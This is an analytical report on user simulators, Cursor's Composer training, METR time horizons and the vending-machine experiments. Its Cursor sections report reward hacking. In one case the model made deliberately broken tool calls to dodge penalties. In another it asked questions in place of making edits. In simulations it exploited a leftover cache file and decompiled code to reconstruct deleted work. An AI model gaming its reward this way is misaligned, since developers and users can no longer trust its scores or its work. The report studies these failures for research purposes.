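If 2% of a simulator's messages contain an accusation, compared with 6% of people's, the score is 100 × (2 × 2) / (2 + 6) = 50. The score depends only on the ratio, so 0.2% against 0.6% would also score 50, and a rare habit counts as much as a common one. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator that made every customer slightly impatient could match a population in which most people are patient and a few are furious.

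The index has two more components. One asks whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in band b, N is the total number of tasks, and the p's are the agent's success rates. The other component compares survey answers, and falls as the model's ratings of the agent move away from the human ratings.

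The User-Sim Index is the simple average of its six components. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the 31 simulators. The column for people shows how closely the three groups of participants matched one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 | 42.3 |
| Information | 86.6 | 97.9 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 | 13.5 |
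| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 | 5.9 |
| Task outcomes, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 | 3.8 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 | 23.1 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 | 16.7 |

Style and survey ratings account for about two-thirds of the gap. Some of the style counts, such as how often a customer types a dash, should hardly affect an agent's work. Task outcomes matter more, and the difference in those is small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet equalled the human figure, with an ECE of 0.081, although it scored only 60.3 on the whole index. The human figure isn't very hard to match, though, because each group held only one conversation per task, so chance alone makes the groups differ.

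### What people do differently

The simulated customers were generally wordier and more polite than the participants. They also gave the agent more information at once. GPT-4o is an old model now, but its figures show the pattern:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
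| A change of plan or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". That didn't work, so the participant tried a username, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, the conversation took three. GPT-4o gave the name and zip code in full sentences, said without being asked that it had no order number, and then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

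The simulated customers' reactions to mistakes are more worrying for training. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the human participant twice replied that it was the wrong reservation. In the same situation, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. An agent that practises with customers like this can get away with errors that a person would reject.

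Simulators err in different directions. GPT-4o sounded unsure twice as often as people did, and in one conversation it played a customer who wondered whether they were cursed with bad luck. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, used phrases of certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

These counts come from crude word lists and text patterns. The figures for reactions to errors cover every message, not only those that follow a mistake. They show that simulators complain less and change course more than people do, but not that errors cause the difference.

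### Easier customers and higher success rates

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest, an effect Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It did worse with all four specialised simulators than with humans. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

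Newer models may be even easier customers. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues report that the agent succeeds 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play the customer. They say the agent is GPT-5.5, but their figure for human customers is the same 63.6% that the earlier study measured with GPT-5.2. If they reused that figure, part of the increase comes from a better agent.

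Simulated customers who are too easy also waste training, because in RL the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, all eight attempts succeed in about 25% of groups of eight at a success rate of 84%, but in only about 3% at 63.6%.

Participants' mistakes may also have lowered the human figure. Unlike real customers, participants were following a script, and one who misread it or forgot the second of two requests could make a competent agent fail the database check. The 14-point difference between people and the easiest simulator is therefore an upper estimate of how much simulated cooperation helped the agent. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reuse 483 of the human conversations and account for such mistakes by attributing each failure to the agent, the user or the environment.

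### Ratings and the database check

Language models judge an agent's manner more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, and its scores were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% of the scale overall. It was slightly stricter than people on whether the agent had completed the task. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training the agent as if customers already liked it.

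Participants were about as likely to think the agent had succeeded whether the rule-based verifier scored the conversation 0 or 1. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations it scored 0, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it scored 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same for both scores.

The verifier can be right when customers disagree with it. A customer can't see the database, and may leave happy after the agent has refunded the wrong card or bent a rule in the customer's favour. Some conversations end in a correct refusal, as with the traveller whose ticket was non-cancellable. When participants said a policy had blocked their request, the verifier scored 81% of cases as 1. A shop needs both correct records and customers who come back, but an agent trained only on the database check gets no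 reward for bringing customers back.

### Whether stronger models imitate people better

OpenAI's stronger models generally scored higher on the User-Sim Index, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 62.1, GPT-4o at 71.2 and GPT-5.1 at 73.5. Google's scores fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. A likely reason for the lower scores is that developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, which real customers often are not.

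Phan and colleagues scored newer models against the same human data, but left out the survey ratings. On the resulting five-part index, GPT-5.5 scores 76.7 and Claude Opus 5 scores 69.3, compared with 91.8 for people. Without the survey ratings, the earlier scores were 76.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 56.4 for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's models have improved a good deal, but the best score for a general-purpose model has barely risen.

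Telling a model to behave more like a person isn't a reliable fix either. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on one small model, so a better prompt might work.

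### How well the participants represent customers

The participants had nothing at stake, whereas someone who is really owed $989.70 might write three angry paragraphs, ask for a manager or ring the bank. The participants may have kept their messages very short partly because they were being paid to do an online task and wanted to finish it. The study can't separate these effects.

The researchers kept only the human conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly. One researcher had labelled 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that this researcher had accepted. If GPT-5 tended to reject the more erratic customers, the human sample is less erratic than it should be.

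In a second comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made moderate tasks look too easy and the hardest ones look too hard. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The hardest tasks probably looked too hard partly by chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row has often been unlucky and tends to do better on later attempts.

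Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulator represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An agent that trains only with simulated customers would get less practice with the people it already serves worst. Generating more conversations with the same simulator won't fix this lack of coverage.

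Both studies use short customer-service conversations with clear goals. They measure how simulators affect the evaluation of an agent, but neither trains an agent. An inaccurate simulator can still be useful for training, as with the simulated office software.

### Training with more realistic users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used RL to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a 14B model instructed to play a human user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had typed in WildChat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers compared the trained assistants with the original on WildBench, a set of held-out WildChat conversations, using other language models as judges. For two of the assistants,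 they also asked people to choose.

| Simulated user in training | Wins over the original, WildBench | Wins over the original, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play from an instruction | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | |
| Role-play with assigned personalities | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. They couldn't tell the assistant trained on role-play from the original, even though its scores with its own simulated user had risen a lot. They preferred the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator to the original, and chose it over the role-play version 57.3% of the time. This human test matters more than WildBench because WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data.

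A larger role-playing simulator didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned one did. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but not significant in maths or coding, where there is usually a right answer whatever the user is like.

This is good evidence against the weakest claim about real experience, that real traces only save time. A bigger model, the obvious way to use more computing power on role-play, didn't make up for the missing human data. The result also fits the more modest claim that developers need real traces to build the simulator, but here they needed far more than a few hundred. However, nobody had to collect the real conversations for this purpose, and the assistant itself trained only on simulated ones. The assistants were small, the writing tasks involved no tools, and a 58% win rate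 is a moderate gain.

Other developers are trying to make simulators more human. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to reason about a user's state of mind before it replies, although the version in the 31-model comparison came last, with a score of 46.9. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge can't tell its messages from a real user's. But sounding human may not be enough for training, because Kantharuban and Mueller found that the simulators with the most natural conversation were often not the ones that reproduced the agent's real successes and failures.

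Phan and colleagues come closest to closing the gap for customer service. They trained a 9B simulator, also called MIMESIS, on human conversations, including some where people recorded their private reasons and reactions. They identified 13 difficult habits in these conversations, such as keeping a requirement secret, adding new demands once the agent has met the old ones, and refusing to answer questions. They then used RL to teach the simulator to show these habits at plausible moments.

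The simulator's ECE is 0.069, slightly better than the 0.081 between groups of people, so agents succeed with it about as often as they do with the participants. But it doesn't write like them. It scores 51.8 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people, and on another benchmark a language-model judge could tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

Agents also learned more from training with MIMESIS. Across eight environments, they averaged 29.5 points with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents that trained with GPT-5.5. Extra coaching based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the MIMESIS average to 31.1. But all nine test users were language models, so these results don't show that the agents would do better with people.

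The conversations were also short. Suh and colleagues stopped theirs after five exchanges, and MIMESIS practised its difficult habits for at most eight turns. That is long enough for a customer to be awkward, but a colleague who agrees to a plan on Monday, hears something from a client on Wednesday and quietly works against the plan on Friday needs a memory and interests of her own, which none of these simulators had to provide.

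## Cursor's coding agent: simulated sessions and live users

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has enough real users that its developers don't have to rely on simulated ones. A programmer gives the agent an instruction, watches it change some files, and then keeps the changes, undoes them or complains. The company trains its own models, called Composer, for this agent. Most of their training takes place in simulated sessions, but some uses the reactions of people at work, and Cursor has published details of both. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. The Composer research was all published under the old name.

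### Composer 2's simulated sessions

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of this training. In the first, the model continued pretraining (learning to predict the next piece of text) on a large dataset of mostly code. To test whether this stage helped, Cursor's researchers gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of the extra pretraining, then trained all three with identical RL. The copies that predicted code better also earned more reward after the same number of RL steps.

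It is unclear how much of this code came from users' sessions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, agreed with his interviewer that Cursor's position gives it unusual access to coding data.

The second stage was RL in simulated Cursor sessions. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine, with a codebase and the software needed to run it. The agent has nearly the same tools as in the product, supported by a separate copy of Cursor's servers. Cassano says that Cursor buys no environments from suppliers, because GitHub has a vast number of public repositories and a model can install whatever each one needs. These environments are at the third level of realism, with real files but simulated sessions. An attempt might take 50 turns and five to ten minutes, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which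 ran the model during RL. Cassano wants the simulation to match the product as closely as possible because the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

The researchers also changed the RL formula given earlier. They subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score but don't divide by the standard deviation. Composer's score includes small penalties for things like wasted effort, and the division can inflate them. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 1 and the last, which is equally correct, scores 0.99 because it took too long. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the slow attempt −2.65, the same as if it had failed and scored 0. Without the division, it gets −0.009, whereas a failed attempt in its place would get −0.875.

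The penalty for effort rises more slowly as a task gets longer:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

The variable x measures effort by combining the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which starts at 1 and falls as x grows. A needless search therefore adds a larger penalty in a quick fix than in a task with hundreds of tool calls.

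Long tasks can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once (about 200,000 tokens for Composer). During RL, the model practises summarising its work and continuing from the summary alone. The final reward applies to the whole attempt, including the summaries. For example, if a summary leaves out the file that caused a bug, the attempt will probably fail, and training makes summaries like it less likely. Cassano says some attempts run to millions of tokens this way. The researchers found that these summaries led to fewer errors than summaries written in response to a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

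### CursorBench

Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a benchmark it built from its own engineers' sessions. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that a tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task pairs a real request with a solution that somebody accepted. Here the company uses records of real work for testing, not training.

The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, about 18 to 26 times as many as the 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Its description has 390 characters, a third or less of the 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

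In one task, an engineer complains that a process reported failure after three attempts although the second and third had succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a tool that converts the code to an older form, and the bug lets an error from one attempt carry over into the next. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes another task that consists of a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when a program failed, followed by the single word "fix".

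These tasks are messier than those in most coding benchmarks, but they aren't very long. Jain writes that each fits within one session. On version 3.1 of the benchmark, Cursor's leaderboard lists an average of 37 steps for Composer 2.5, the next model in the series. Jain also concedes that the number of changed lines is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a rival benchmark that also has short descriptions but makes tasks harder by setting stricter quality standards as well as requiring bigger changes.

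All the scores below come from Cursor's own test set-up.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, but less on the public tests. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is 73.0%, and by that figure Composer 2 gained almost nothing there. CursorBench may measure skills that the public tests miss. But Cursor also trained Composer 2 with the product's tools on the kinds of request its users make most often, so we should expect a large gain on a test made from Cursor sessions.

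Cursor also has a commercial interest in these scores. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that the company now uses in its marketing. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that using internal sessions meant "completely avoiding train-set contamination". A few months later, however, the company accidentally trained another model, Grok 4.5, on an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. It disclosed this in *Introducing Grok 4.5* and said the mistake gave the model an advantage of unknown size.

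Independent tests suggest that the Composer models are good even if CursorBench overstates their ability. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's coding tool.

### Training on live users

Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real programmers, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs the new version through CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release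 several versions in a day.

The short cycle keeps the data nearly "on-policy", which means that it comes from the same version of the model that the training then adjusts. Suppose Monday's users complain that the agent writes too many comments in their code. If Cursor keeps training on those complaints after the model has already cut back, the model will end up writing too few. A developer can correct for old data by weighting each trace by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was:

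w = Π π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

But this correction becomes unstable over long traces. If the new model is 1% more likely to make each of 500 choices, w is about 145, so one old trace counts as much as 145 fresh ones. Jackson and colleagues say that live training is already noisy with fresh data, and that old data would also make it easier to push a behaviour too far.

Part of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each request. Dzhulgakov explains that the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation, but a real programmer asks once. If the result annoys her, Cursor can't tell whether the model did badly or the request was nearly impossible. Differences in difficulty average out only over many users, which helps explain why each update needs so much data.

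Live training also needs a usable model to start from. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so they won't provide the feedback to improve it. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, then adds the live stage, which Dzhulgakov calls "the cherry on top".

Jackson and colleagues report three results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare what happens:

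| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without starting values, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80% of edits had stayed before, about 82% stayed afterwards. This modest improvement is probably real, because Cursor has enough users to detect a change that small.

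The figures also don't show that the improvement required real users. The model might have improved as much if Cursor had used the same computing power for more simulated sessions. A fairer test would compare three copies of one model: one given live training, one given the same amount of extra simulated training, and one given neither. Cursor seems well placed to run this test but has not published one.

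### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Both problems that Jackson and colleagues describe arose because the model could avoid penalties. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

A simplified calculation shows the incentive. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the model's chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns an average of

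p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.3 this is −0.4, so a broken call scores higher. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad results. If a broken call scores −1, an honest attempt has a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of success.

The second problem was that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and there was no penalty for asking a question instead. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. They write that editing would otherwise have declined steeply.

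This problem is harder to fix than the first, because a good agent asks questions when a request is ambiguous. If Cursor penalized every question, the model would learn to guess. Knowing when to ask is a large part of messy work, and the model learned it badly from real programmers with real tasks, because their reactions reached it only through a formula Cursor had written, which had a gap.

Caution about risky edits could also inflate the A/B results. If the first measure is the share of edits that stay, a model that avoids risky edits will do better on it without writing better code. The published results don't include the share of requests that led to an edit in each group, so they can't rule this out.

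### What users notice and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Jain offers some support for this, writing that live tests catch versions of the agent whose output looks correct to an automatic grader but works less well for programmers.

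The evidence on cheating is weaker. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the model, not because users complained, and it caught cheating in simulation in much the same way. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. Once, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API, the set of commands other programs use to work with a piece of software. Automated monitoring tools helped Cursor find both tricks, so developers can notice cheating in a simulation without live users.

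A more basic objection is that users can accept code without checking it. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", which is the point in dispute. A programmer may keep code with a security hole that nobody finds for a year, or delete correct code because she has changed her mind about the feature. In the customer-service study by Zhou and colleagues, people reported success in most of the conversations that the verifier had scored as failures. Programmers are probably better judges than those customers, since they can read the code and run it. But they don't always do so, and a model trained on their reactions could learn to write code that merely looks right.

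Tests in a simulation can catch some of this code, because broken code can fail a test even if it looks good. But users quickly notice confusing explanations and needlessly complicated solutions, which tests can't detect. This is a good reason to use both kinds of training, though it doesn't show how much live training helps.

### Later models and longer tasks

Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, relied much more on simulation. Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. On CursorBench 3.1, which is harder than the version in the earlier table, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2 and 31.9% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor attributes the improvement to more training, more complex environments and new training methods. It gives no new figures for live training.

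One of the new methods gives the model feedback on individual steps of a long task. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task. The mistake barely affects the final reward because it is only one of hundreds of calls. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This method doesn't need a reaction from a user.

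The published gains from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2.5 therefore came mainly with more pretraining and more simulated practice. This is evidence against the claim that agents need large numbers of real traces, at least for coding tasks that take minutes. The evidence fits the modest version of the claim better, because Cursor used real sessions to build its benchmark and modelled its training tasks on common uses of the product.

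Cursor and SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and programmers' real interactions with agents. The training also used difficult simulated problems, for which engineers specified the task and large groups of agents built the environment. Cursor did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the user data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data helped.

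Most of this experience also comes from short tasks. Cursor says the first Composer model completed most turns in under 30 seconds, and Jackson and colleagues say Composer usually gets a user's feedback within an hour. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A programmer who reacts to an edit every ten minutes gives feedback 48 times in an eight-hour day, compared with once for a programmer who hands over the whole day's work.

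Longer tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle. Cursor would update the model almost five times during a 24-hour task, so much of the trace would come from older versions. Cassano accepts that the company will have to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes tasks that would take a person hours as future work.

Cursor has since begun to offer much longer tasks. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent tracks months of work and can delegate parts of it to thousands of other agents. These projects could give Cursor long real-world traces that few other developers have. But the outcome of a month-long project would arrive about 144 five-hour cycles after the project began, and it would be very hard to tell from a single user verdict which agents had made a mistake.

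## Test scores compared with results in real work

Several groups have checked whether agents that score well in tests also do well in real work. METR asked programmers to review code that had passed a benchmark's tests, and Anthropic let an agent run a shop in its office. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents disappointed all three groups at first, though the shop has since improved. This could be because their training lacked records of real work. It could also be because the benchmark's verifier passes inadequate work, or because the agent lacks context that an employee would have, loses track of its earlier work, or misjudges what matters.

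### How METR measured messiness

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. They timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks and estimated the rest, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted the curve

p = σ[β(log h − log t)],

where p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter.

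Kwa and colleagues also rated about 100 of the longer tasks, giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes that can't be undone, or instructions that don't fully explain the scoring. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

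Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that trend stayed linear, a research-paper task with a messiness score of 9 would have a success rate 47 points below that of an average task of the same length. This is only a rough guide, because no task in the set was that messy. The raters also chose features that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for later models.

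However, agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This counts against the idea that agents improve at tidy tasks but get stuck on messy ones.

Even the messier tasks were quite tidy, since a program scored every task and none involved working with other agents or people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues from differences like these that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. That goes too far, because the tasks include programming skills that employers pay for, but he is right that a trend on mildly messy tasks may not continue on very messy ones.

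Mess can also affect people and models differently. Kwa and colleagues changed a task that required finding a fact in a folder of reports. They gave the files uninformative names and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the file had "ARA report" in its name, so o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

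A small experiment with METR's own code shows that context matters. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models of the time failed at it in about 30 attempts. Across the problems, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, so a time horizon probably describes a capable newcomer's work better than an experienced employee's. An agent could get some of the missing knowledge from documents or a conversation, without any training.

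### Time horizons longer than the tests can measure

By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about three hours for GPT-5 six months earlier. But METR's range of uncertainty for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

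METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged task set contained relatively few such tasks for the latest models.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all off by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

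Equal steps on the chart may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR released a new version of its time horizon chart on 20 November, alongside Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none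 of them useful.

### Code that passes its tests but not a review

A patch passes SWE-bench Verified if the repaired software passes a set of tests. In a real project it must also satisfy a maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. METR (2026) measured the difference by asking four maintainers of three well-known Python projects to review 296 patches from five models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

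Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 31 that had failed, to see whether the tests reject good work. That happened on only one of 27 issues. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a person and which from a model.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written for the same issues. They accepted only 68%, although all 47 had gone into the real project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap was 35 points before the adjustment, so nearly a third of it came from strictness that maintainers also apply to human work.

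Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Newer models improved in ways the tests don't measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

The most direct explanation is that the tests didn't measure everything the maintainers wanted. Missing context also plays a part, because a project's conventions may be obvious only to the people who work on it. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. It also notes that each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents need many records of real work to write acceptable code.

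It does support the earlier point about Cursor, that tests can't detect code that works but is needlessly complicated. Real review comments could give an agent this feedback during training, and perhaps a language model that has read the project's guidelines could too.

METR's results have limits. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. The gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments seemed to widen over time, but METR calls the evidence weak, and the trend largely disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model at each date. Newer models may also do better. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as "Flawed", which gives developers less reason to rely on its scores.

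### A simulated shop and a real one

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent emails suppliers, looks up products and checks its stock and money. A second agent stands in for the person who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each job is simple, but a full run uses more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot what they had ordered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's context window filled up, so limited memory probably wasn't the main cause.

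The simulated customers in Vending-Bench can't speak to the agent. A formula calculates how much they buy, based on factors such as the price, the day and the weather. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its customers were employees, who sent it requests over Slack. Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, helped run the experiment.

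Claudius lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes. It also gave employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were employees. At one point it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and around 1 April it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer.

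The last of these episodes resembles the breakdowns in Vending-Bench, so the simulation had given some warning of it. It couldn't have given warning of the discounts, because its customers had no way to ask for them. Another simulation might, since the simulated customers in MIMESIS, described earlier, make new demands after the agent has met the old ones.

In the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It added software for keeping customer records, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager and opened shops in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

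| Failure | Possible in Vending-Bench? | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Yes | Largely stopped |
| Giving in to persuasive customers | No, customers can't talk | Less common, but still a problem |
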